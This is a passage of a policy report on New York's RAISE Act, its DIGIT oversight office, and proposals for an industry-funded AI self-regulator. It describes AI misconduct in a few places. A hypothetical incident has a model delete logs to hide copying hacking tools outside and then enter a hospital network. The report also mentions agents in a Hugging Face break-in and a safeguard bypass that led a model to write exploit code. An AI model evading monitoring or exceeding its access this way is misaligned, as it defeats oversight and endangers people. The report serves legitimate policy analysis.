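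The legislature passed a first version in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill placed broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity". According to Loring's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the agreed changes included lower penalties, a revenue threshold, and a new oversight office inside DFS. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act*, the first version also barred companies from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, has no such ban and mostly regulates what companies disclose.

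### Who has to comply

The Act defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer can pass the threshold while improving an existing model. The law applies to models developed, released or run at least partly in New York, even if the company is based elsewhere. Academic research at the state's accredited universities is exempt.

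Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only a handful of companies meet that threshold. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A lab that has raised billions of dollars but hasn't sold anything yet could fall below the threshold, however dangerous its models are.

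Smaller frontier developers still have to publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the Act's section on fines covers only large developers, so it sets no fine for smaller ones that ignore these duties.

### What the companies have to file

Hochul named the new office the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, much as California's SB 53 already requires. The rules resemble bank regulation mostly in the developers' obligations to DIGIT.

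| What a large developer owes DIGIT | When | Closest equivalent in banking |
|---|---|---|
| A disclosure statement about the company and its owners | Every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially | A licence application, but without an approval step |
| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models | Every three months, unless DIGIT agrees to another schedule | A quarterly financial report |
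| A report of each critical safety incident | Within 72 hours | The notice of a serious cyberattack that banks owe DFS, also within 72 hours |
| A share of what it costs DIGIT to run the scheme | When DFS assesses it | The fees banks pay for their own supervision |

Companies register through an online portal that the state opened in November 2026. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that a company sets up access, confirms that the person filing may act for it, and submits the disclosure statement. The statement gives the names the company trades under, its New York offices and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company names only owners with 50% or more, so many developers will have few or no owners to name once they sell shares to the public. Bank regulators ask who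 owns a bank partly so that they can keep unsuitable owners out, but DIGIT has no power to do this.

The quarterly summaries are probably more useful, because developers often run their most advanced models internally before release, sometimes with weaker safeguards. Under DFS guidance, the summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter. But DIGIT may not be able to compare them, because the Act prescribes no method for assessing catastrophic risk and requires only a summary. Banks, by contrast, prepare their quarterly reports under common accounting rules, which let a supervisor compare one bank with another.

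DIGIT could improve on this without new legislation. The Act lets it write regulations and consider new reporting or publication requirements, including more information after an incident. This is one of the law's better features, because a fixed list of questions would quickly go out of date. But the additions the Act describes all concern information, and it doesn't mention setting safety standards for the models themselves.

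### One incident, deadline by deadline

Suppose a large developer uses an unreleased model to write code for its own systems. On Tuesday, March 2, 2027, an engineer notices gaps in the logs of the model's activity. The gaps could be due to an ordinary bug, so no deadline applies yet.

The Act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. The first two are death or injury caused by an outsider gaining access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and death or injury caused by the developer losing control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

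From there, the case might go like this:

1. **Monday, March 8, 10 a.m.** Investigators establish that the model deleted log entries to hide that it had copied hacking tools to an outside server. The company now has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the 72 hours begin, even though the investigation isn't finished.
2. **Tuesday, March 9, 2 p.m.** They discover that the model has also got into a hospital's network and could switch off equipment there. That is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so the company has until 2 p.m. on Wednesday to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
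3. **Thursday, March 11, 10 a.m.** The report to DIGIT is due. The form has to cover the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The company may amend the report later.
4. **Friday, April 30.** The company owes DIGIT its summary of internal risk assessments for January to March.
5. **From January 2028.** DIGIT publishes its first annual report, where the incident may appear in anonymous form, combined with others.

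DIGIT must review the incident report and may pass it to the attorney general or another agency. The Act doesn't give DIGIT the power to read the logs or order the company to turn the model off.

It isn't clear whether OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under these rules. Nobody was hurt, so the incident would qualify only as deception, and OpenAI could argue that the exercise was meant to provoke such conduct. New York could answer that the exercise was meant to test hacking and that nobody had asked the agents to deceive OpenAI. The two sides might also disagree about when the 72 hours began, since the period starts when a company knows enough to justify believing that an incident has occurred, even if it doesn't yet believe so.

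### The powers DIGIT doesn't have

The Act doesn't give DIGIT the right to examine a developer on site, question its staff or demand whatever documents it wants. DIGIT's parent department, NYDFS, routinely does this at financial companies, and its superintendent wrote in a letter that examiners check cybersecurity in all their regular examinations.

DIGIT also can't order a developer to make a model safer. The closest requirement is that a large developer must follow its own published framework, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't. This gives a company's promises some legal force, but it also encourages the company to promise less. A company can rewrite an inconvenient commitment, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

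It is slightly less clear whether DIGIT can withdraw permission to operate, because one section reads like a licensing law. It bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement and a paid-up fee. But the text doesn't authorize DIGIT to refuse or cancel a registration because a model is dangerous. If a company doesn't file, DIGIT can, after a hearing, charge it $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a whole year. The Act leaves other laws in force, so the attorney general might be able to use one of them to stop an unregistered company. When the portal opened, a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against such a company would work, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

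The larger fines are small too. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, those are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would take in $3 million in about half an hour. The FRONTIER Act would impose fines of up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. Repeated violations of New York's law could lead to larger total fines, and a lawsuit might make embarrassing documents public, which may deter companies more than the fines do. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17.

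A reasonable defence of such a light law is that nobody yet knows what stricter rules should require. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing a technical rulebook now, but it is weaker against letting an official look at the logs, since inspections don't require a rulebook and are one way to learn what it should contain.

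At the end of October 2026, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the original law, and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill they call RAISE Act 2.0, which would make DIGIT much more like a bank supervisor. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that independent examiners licensed by the state would evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments. DIGIT could limit the computing power a company uses for training or automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk, and the attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities. Developers would also report every quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated. The bill covers companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, so it would include a well-funded lab with nothing to sell.

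### Why the financial regulator got the job

DFS dates from 2011, when New York merged its banking and insurance departments. It licenses money transmitters and cryptocurrency companies as well as banks and insurers, so it is used to dealing with private firms that know more about their products than it does. But its cybersecurity rules apply only indirectly to those firms' technology suppliers. In a presentation on the rules, Herring (2022) listed Google and Microsoft among the suppliers that the rules did not cover directly, even though the banks using those suppliers had to comply.

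Those cybersecurity rules are probably the main reason for the choice. Loring points to the department's reputation for enforcing them aggressively, and contrasts it with California's emergency services office, which receives that state's incident reports. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the Act's other main sponsor, also used the rules as a precedent. In Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, he imagined a company that spends six months testing a model and loses customers to a rival that spends three, so that next time both test for three months or less. He argued that minimum standards had stopped companies from cutting corners like this in cybersecurity and could do the same for AI. The comparison only partly fits the final Act, which makes companies describe their testing but doesn't set a minimum amount.

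DFS has some experience with AI. In May 2026 it sent the companies it regulates two letters about frontier models that can find and exploit software flaws much faster than people can, according to Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI*. But advising a bank on how to defend itself against a model is quite different from judging whether the model's developer has it under control, and critics can fairly ask whether DFS has people who can judge that.

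DIGIT's first full-time employee was Marc Gilman, whom Hochul appointed in September as deputy director for the RAISE Act. He had been general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, which sells security and compliance software, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. The state budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and a compliance team, but hadn't said how many people the office would eventually employ. DFS staff with backgrounds in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that the state's technology and homeland security agencies were helping. For comparison, a draft bill in Congress would have authorised $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

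The state is addressing the shortage of expertise with a new research centre at Binghamton University, which will test AI systems and help DIGIT review the companies' safety frameworks. More than 80 scientists will contribute, using computing power from Empire AI, a state-backed consortium. The centre should help a lot with published frameworks and released models. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that it can study only what companies disclose publicly. It therefore cannot examine the unreleased models that labs run internally, which are the subject of the quarterly summaries.

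Large developers will eventually pay DIGIT's direct and indirect costs of running the scheme. The Act divides these costs among them in proportional shares but doesn't specify the basis for the proportions. If five companies registered and split $10.4 million evenly, each would owe about $2.1 million, more than the maximum fine for a first violation. Charging developers spares taxpayers and could pay for better staff as the work grows. A few companies will therefore fund the office that supervises them, but they can't lawfully withhold the money when they dislike its conclusions.

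### Secret reports, and who else could read them

Incident reports are exempt from New York's freedom of information law, and lawmakers evidently meant to exempt the quarterly summaries too. The Act requires DIGIT to limit access to the summaries to authorized staff. But the exemption for internal-risk assessments has a small drafting error. It cites the section on public frameworks instead of the section that requires the summaries. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, but a journalist could challenge that reading.

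Secrecy makes it harder for the public to tell whether DIGIT is doing its job. AI developers can't justify it by the risk of a bank run, as banks can, but they have other reasons for it. An incident report might explain how a model got past its controls, which would help anyone trying to make another model do the same. Companies are also more likely to be frank if rivals can't read their reports. The annual report is meant to give the public some information, but because so few companies are involved, DIGIT may have to leave out a lot to keep them anonymous.

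Secrecy may also keep other states from learning about a danger to their own residents. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports securely through an existing financial-regulatory platform. This is a sensible choice because state financial regulators already have to cooperate over companies that do business in many states. New York wouldn't need a new law, because the Act already lets DIGIT send incident reports and internal-risk summaries to other government bodies at its discretion.

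The harder problems arise in the states that receive the reports. New York can exempt a report from its own disclosure law but not from Ohio's, so DIGIT would want to know how each state protects what it receives. Each additional recipient also gives hackers another target. A state with no frontier AI law might have little power to act on a warning, although its hospitals and utilities could still prepare.

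### Other states, and Congress

Industry groups and some policy analysts worry that each state will write its own version of these rules. In January, the Center for Data Innovation's *New York’s AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) argued that New York had added friction and moved the country away from a single national approach. So far the differences look manageable. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded in February that the heavy extra burden many had predicted had not appeared. California allows 15 days to report an incident and New York allows 72 hours, but a company that reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines. Illinois's SB 315 adds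 independent audits, which are a bigger difference, and a few more additions of that size would strengthen the critics' case.

The federal government could also override state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order favouring a light federal standard and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with it. An executive order doesn't cancel a state law by itself, as Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* points out, so the department would have to win in court. By February 2026 it had given no public sign of challenging any particular state law, according to Mondaq's *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push*.

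Congress is the more serious threat, because a federal statute can displace state law. In June 2026, Trahan and Obernolte, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, circulated a draft that would have barred states from regulating how companies develop frontier models. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* quotes one of the draft's co-sponsors, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warning against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Five months later the politics had changed. Trahan's revisions to the FRONTIER Act would spare stronger state laws, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte.

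The RAISE Act partly provides for a federal law that doesn't override state laws. If the federal government adopts incident-reporting rules at least as strict as New York's, DIGIT can let developers follow those instead, provided they send New York a copy of each report at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) finds similar provisions in the California and Illinois laws. New York's option covers only incident reports, so developers would still have to register, pay their share and submit quarterly summaries.

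## A FINRA for AI: industry-funded self-regulation under government oversight

New York put an existing financial regulator in charge of overseeing AI developers. In Washington, much of the debate in the summer of 2026 was about a different arrangement, in which AI companies would fund a private body to write and enforce their rules under a federal agency's supervision. Lawyers call such a body a self-regulatory organisation, or SRO. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American securities brokers under the SEC.

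### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit, but nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public has to belong to it, so a firm it expels usually has to leave the business. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, which help fund it, according to Antena 3's *Mark Zuckerberg a avut o discuție secretă cu Donald Trump, sfârșită prost*. Its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*).

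Suppose FINRA wants brokers to keep better records of the advice they give to elderly customers. Its staff draft a rule, the board approves it, and FINRA files it with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC normally has 45 days to approve the rule, reject it or open a longer proceeding, which can extend the total to 240 days. After approval, the rule binds every member with the force of law.

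FINRA's examiners then check whether firms comply. Most firms settle when examiners find a violation. A firm that fights the charge goes before a hearing panel and can appeal to a council inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. Penalties range from fines to expulsion, and FINRA can bar an individual broker from the industry.

Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, electricity grid reliability and horse racing. A private body for AI could draw on people who know the industry and can draft rules faster than civil servants. It could also pay market salaries. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, which Congress would never let a government agency pay.

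### FINRA's record

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 largely let stock exchanges govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". In 1938 the Maloney Act extended this approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and they formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become FINRA.

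Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power. More rules and disciplinary decisions became subject to federal approval or review, and the SEC could rewrite a self-regulatory organisation's rules or enforce the law against its members directly. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls this gradual shift of authority to the SEC the federalisation of self-regulation, and accepts that some of it was justified.

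Even with those powers, the NASD missed a serious problem in its own market. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on Nasdaq, which the NASD owned and policed, rarely quoted many popular stocks in odd eighths of a dollar. This held the gap between the buying and selling price at 25 cents or more, and the dealers kept the difference. Two years later the SEC concluded that the NASD had failed to investigate properly and had let the dealers influence it too much.

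In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public records to follow individual advisers across the United States from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, a category that includes customer disputes ending in a settlement. These advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to engage in new misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of this group found work in the industry again within a year, often at firms that already employed many offenders.

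Customers can look up a broker's history, but brokers can ask arbitrators to erase customer complaints from it. *Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) found that brokers who had succeeded in erasing a complaint were more than three times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. The erased complaints therefore contained information that customers could have used. FINRA tightened the process in 2023, and many requests now need unanimous approval from three arbitrators.

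*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, has concluded there is "little evidence" that FINRA can adequately police brokers. That is a bit harsh, because nobody knows how much misconduct there would be if the SEC did the job alone, and researchers could measure the problem only because FINRA publishes so many records. But brokerage is a favourable case for self-regulation, because offences are common, victims complain, and examiners can learn from thousands of cases. An AI regulator would have far fewer.

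### The Fable 5 shutdown and the June frameworks

In June 2026 the US government twice intervened in the release of AI models without a settled procedure. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both under export controls, a legal tool designed for physical goods. The South African news site TechCentral reports that researchers at Amazon had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says the researchers simply asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model identified vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code to exploit them, according to the company.

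Anthropic replied that less capable rival models could do the same, but it had to disable both models worldwide overnight. It restored access about two weeks later, after negotiations that it said had no rules. Around the same time, OpenAI significantly changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies considered the government's response excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

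The three leading American developers also published proposals for federal law that month, but they disagreed about who should have the power to stop a release.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | Could a release be stopped? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2 | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department | No, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline |
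| Anthropic, June 10 | The developer and at least one independent evaluator | Yes, by the government |
| Google, June, developed by Demis Hassabis in July | An industry-funded SRO under federal supervision | Not at first, but passing the tests would later become compulsory |

Anthropic modeled its proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. It wanted fines to be based on a company's worldwide revenue and to rise with each violation. Its rules would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research.

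OpenAI's tests would be compulsory, but much would depend on whether CAISI could keep up. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that there is still no agreed way to measure some of the main risks that OpenAI's plan covers, including loss of control. The plan would also override state laws, possibly years before the federal tests meant to replace them were ready.

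### The Hassabis and Bessent plans

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own version of the SRO on July 14. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests had proved reliable, any frontier model, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass them before it could be offered in the United States. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. A board with a majority of independent technical experts would run the body, which could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

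The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed the plan, and Elon Musk called it "a good starting point for discussions". Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal, which carried the story, says the regulator was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about AI-enabled cyberattacks and technology companies tired of improvised restrictions. Officials hadn't decided how to fund it, what it would test or what the SEC would do.

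An important limit of the comparison is that FINRA, as Antena 3 notes, has little involvement in approving new investment products and mostly regulates how brokers sell them. The body Hassabis proposes would judge a product before anyone could buy it, which is closer to how the Food and Drug Administration treats medicines. FINRA's history therefore offers some evidence about industry funding and discipline, but almost none about whether an SRO can tell a safe product from a dangerous one.

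Thirty days may also be too short. OpenAI's engineers, who knew their own systems, needed about two months to understand the traffic from the Hugging Face break-in. An outside body might finish a fixed set of tests in a month, but it probably couldn't investigate a strange result in that time.

### What had become of the plan by December

In mid-August, senior White House officials previewed the plan to President Trump and, separately, to companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump discussed it by phone with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on August 17. A White House official told Politico that Zuckerberg opposed the plan on the call, but another person said he had only asked for a regulator whose members shared Trump's light-touch approach.

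The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had meanwhile drafted an executive order to create the SRO. By early September the White House was also considering voluntary ratings like the film industry's, according to Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*. Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang also raised objections with Trump. They and Zuckerberg worried about who would sit on the body, and that it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump didn't agree to set it up, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Bessent told a House committee that month that the best guarantee of safety was to hold AI companies liable for what they build, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents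 in accounts*.

李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House told the three leading developers to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory organization (SRO). Nine days later, The Information reported that the companies planned to create the SRO, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

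The Standards Authority for Frontier AI planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would set standards for outside testing before release and for incident reporting, certify auditors, and spell out how companies should carry out their existing safety promises. The companies hadn't decided whether it would test models itself. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that nobody had set out its enforcement powers.

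The planned authority lacks most of what makes FINRA a regulator. No law would make companies join, no agency would approve its rules, and a company that disliked a decision could leave. TechCentral quotes Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, as warning that when compliance is voluntary "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". The authority could still develop shared test methods and a common form for incident reports, which would help any later regulator.

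By early December the government hadn't created an SRO for AI. On December 2, Ramzanali and Lenhart still listed it among the ideas policymakers and commentators had suggested. The voluntary White House accord didn't create a regulator either.

### Mark Thomas's design

Most of these plans include little detail about how the body would work day to day. Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has worked at the White House budget office, filled in many of the details in July. Like Alex Bores in New York, Thomas starts from the worry that competition pushes companies to cut their testing short.

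**Members.** Any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ computing operations would have to join. A supervising agency would control this threshold, because the SRO's existing members could otherwise set the membership rules to suit themselves. The agency would eventually replace the threshold with a test of what models can do.

**Board.** The board would have two or three more independent governors than industry governors. A new independent governor would need majority support from both groups, so that neither could pack the board, and the supervisor could veto the choice. Thomas's *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* (April) proposed a seat for each company. The July version has the companies elect their representatives once there are enough members, so that no one company can push through rules that mainly hurt its rivals.

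Bessent's plan named the SEC as supervisor, and no other agency has as much experience with SROs. But the SEC can't judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and it lacks the security arrangements to handle tests for that. Thomas would build a new supervisor in the Commerce Department around part of CAISI. Commerce tends to favour industry, but Thomas thinks this matters less than it once did, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will and every agency will follow the politics of the White House. Thomas relies on the SRO's board to provide the independence that agencies have lost. Its members would each serve for more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

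A self-regulator would be tempted to write one acceptable set of rules and then stop. Thomas therefore proposes that the supervisor be able to ask for a rule on a particular subject by a fixed date, and write its own if the self-regulator fails to produce a good one. This combines two existing powers. The federal energy regulator can order the power grid's self-regulator to propose a standard but can't do much about a poor response, while the SEC can rewrite a self-regulator's rules.

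A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the SRO, and those companies would pass it on to their customers. If they sold $200 billion of computing in a year, a charge of 0.1% would raise $200 million. That would cover 100 engineers at $1 million each and leave $100 million for running tests. The charge would make the SRO less dependent on any single AI developer, although Google would still pay part of it because it sells computing power as well as developing models. Customers who use the computers for other work, such as weather forecasting, could also bear the charge unless Congress exempted them.

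Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but couldn't vote on them. Thomas compares them to foreign companies that list on American stock exchanges under rules they had no part in writing. Cloud companies and resellers couldn't offer a foreign model until the SRO had certified it.

The developer of an open-weight model has little reason to cooperate with a regulator, because anyone can copy and run the model once its weights are published. Thomas would instead make businesses that offer the model to American customers responsible for compliance. The supervisor would keep a register of models that had passed its tests, and these businesses could use only models on the register. They would also have to declare that they hadn't weakened a model's safeguards by further training.

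Thomas admits that the arrangements for foreign and open models would work better for businesses than for individuals, who can get round a block or run a downloaded model at home. Most use is by businesses, but an attacker might well be an individual. This is probably the design's largest weakness, although every other national scheme shares it. On the day Bloomberg reported on Bessent's plan, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model that Claims Journal described as a rival to more expensive American systems.

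### The Fable 5 dispute under Thomas's rules

The dispute over Fable 5 is a good test, because Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the flaw was. If Thomas's system had existed in June, the dispute might have gone like this:

1. **Before release.** Anthropic submits Fable 5 to a standard set of tests. They include attempts to get round its safeguards, but nobody tries the request that Amazon's researchers will later use. The model passes.
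2. **The discovery.** Amazon's researchers report the flaw. The SRO's staff reproduce it and try the same request on competing models, which lets them check Anthropic's argument that weaker models could do the same.
3. **The finding.** The staff decide that Anthropic should fix the safeguard and monitor users more closely. Anthropic thinks this is excessive, so the two sides enter a process meant to produce a settlement.
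4. **The appeal.** If they can't settle, an adjudicator decides. Anthropic can appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor, and then to a federal court.
5. **An emergency.** If the supervisor believes that waiting would be dangerous, it can act against Anthropic directly and suspend the model.

This would be better than what happened, because Anthropic would know the procedure in advance and rivals with the same flaw would have to fix it too. A worldwide shutdown would also be less likely, since the SRO would have milder remedies to try first.

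But Thomas doesn't say whether the model would stay available during an appeal. For a company whose revenue depends on a new model, this could matter more than the final decision. A company can profit from delay if the model stays available, but if it is withdrawn, a mistaken finding could do most of its damage before anyone corrects it. The Cato Institute suggests that Congress should decide in advance when a company may keep offering a model under temporary safeguards.

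Board governors from AI companies would also have conflicts of interest. OpenAI would gain customers if Fable 5 disappeared, while Google, which has invested in Anthropic, would have reasons to protect it. Thomas expects the board's independent majority to deal with such alliances.

An SRO also would not stop an administration from bypassing the procedure and using export controls again. The R Street Institute, a think tank, warned after the shutdown that the order against Anthropic had become "a standing policy tool", according to TechCentral. Congress would have to separately limit the government's power to issue such orders if it wanted companies to rely on the new system.

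### Would the largest companies control it?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The largest companies could choose tests that suit their own models and impose costs that smaller companies couldn't afford. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk have made similar complaints, though all three also have commercial reasons to resist a body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would help design.

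Thomas replies that every kind of regulation can be captured and that technology companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying. An SRO would at least move some of that influence into a formal process that includes outsiders. Competing companies also have a reason to enforce the rules, because each rule costs some of them more than others, so some company always gains from strict enforcement.

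Rivalry between members is a safeguard when a rule hurts some companies more than others, but not when they would all like the rule to be weak. The Nasdaq dealers were competitors too, but wide price gaps benefited them all, and their own regulator let the practice continue. AI developers might all prefer a short review before release, or a narrow definition of a reportable incident. In those cases, the supervisor's power to write a rule itself is a better safeguard.

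The small number of frontier AI companies makes the problem worse. FINRA's thousands of members include many small brokers whose interests often differ from those of the big Wall Street firms. Fatima Faisal Khan counts roughly five frontier labs. If only five companies voted, electing the industry governors would produce nearly the same board as giving each company a seat. The small number also weakens the case for self-regulation, since a government agency could plausibly examine five companies by itself, as bank examiners do with the largest banks.

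Industry funding is another worry. The Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares it to the system in which banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. FINRA tries to solve this by having more public governors than industry ones, but public governors can develop conflicts of interest over time. The article suggests using only money from outside the industry to define "safe", while companies pay for shared testing equipment. That seems sensible, because testing costs much more than writing the standards.

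In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, rejects the whole approach. She argues that Meta's experiments with self-governance seemed intended mainly to keep the government away, and that AI companies already have to obey laws on negligence, defective products and deception. She wants Congress to add compulsory testing and independent supervision, and to consider breaking up the largest companies. She is criticizing the voluntary self-regulation that Trump was promoting in September, so some of her criticism doesn't apply to an SRO with a strong federal supervisor. But both kinds of self-regulation would need an exemption from antitrust law so that competitors could coordinate on safety, and the Nasdaq case is a reason to keep it narrow.

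The companies' conduct in 2026 also gave critics some evidence. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a draft bill that Anthropic privately shared with lawmakers. It would have overridden several kinds of state law, let developers pay their own evaluators, and made it so hard to block a dangerous model that critics doubted the government would ever do it. After the draft leaked, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it. A company that wants regulation in general can still work to weaken the rules that would apply to it, and an SRO would give it a permanent place to do so.

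### The limit on private power

The US Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give to private organisations. Courts have generally allowed private bodies to help regulate an industry as long as a public agency has the final say. The more a private body can force people to do, the more closely the agency has to control it.

Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA was trying to expel through a fast-track procedure, sued on these grounds. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington concluded that FINRA probably couldn't expel the firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. The ruling was preliminary and didn't stop FINRA from holding its hearing. The judges were concerned that a firm that had already gone out of business would gain little from winning its appeal later.

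The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, which Congress created in 2020, has faced broader challenges. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New Orleans struck down the law because the Federal Trade Commission, which supervises the authority, couldn't change rules it disliked. Congress quickly gave the commission that power. In 2024 the same court accepted the new rulemaking arrangement but rejected the authority's power to investigate and punish people. Two other appeals courts upheld the amended law, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider the question.

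For AI, this suggests that a private body could write tests and inspect companies fairly safely, but shouldn't be able to pull a model from the market without a federal decision. Thomas's design mostly stays within that limit. The supervisor would have to approve every rule, could enforce the rules itself, and would normally handle serious penalties such as suspending a released model.

The Cato Institute argues that this solution undermines the reason for having an SRO. If federal control is weak, a private body exercises public power without enough accountability, but strong control brings the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. Securities self-regulation came under stronger federal control after 1975, and Cato expects the same to happen to a powerful AI regulator.

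If an AI supervisor could take 240 days over a rule, as the SEC can, a new test might arrive after developers had replaced the models it was meant for. Using different procedures for different decisions, as Cato itself recommends, would partly solve this problem. Technical staff could update tests continuously, while a company facing a ban would get a full hearing. But if a company has to pass the tests before it can release a model, making a test harder can amount to banning a product. Congress could approve a range within which staff may change the tests without further approval, and the courts would have to decide how wide that range can be.

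Cato prefers several smaller bodies to one large one. A private organisation for cybersecurity might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set minimum standards for all of them and decide which models count as frontier models. The private bodies would do research, testing and auditing. A federal agency would make any decision to fine a company, compel disclosure or block a model, or would promptly review the decision before it took effect.

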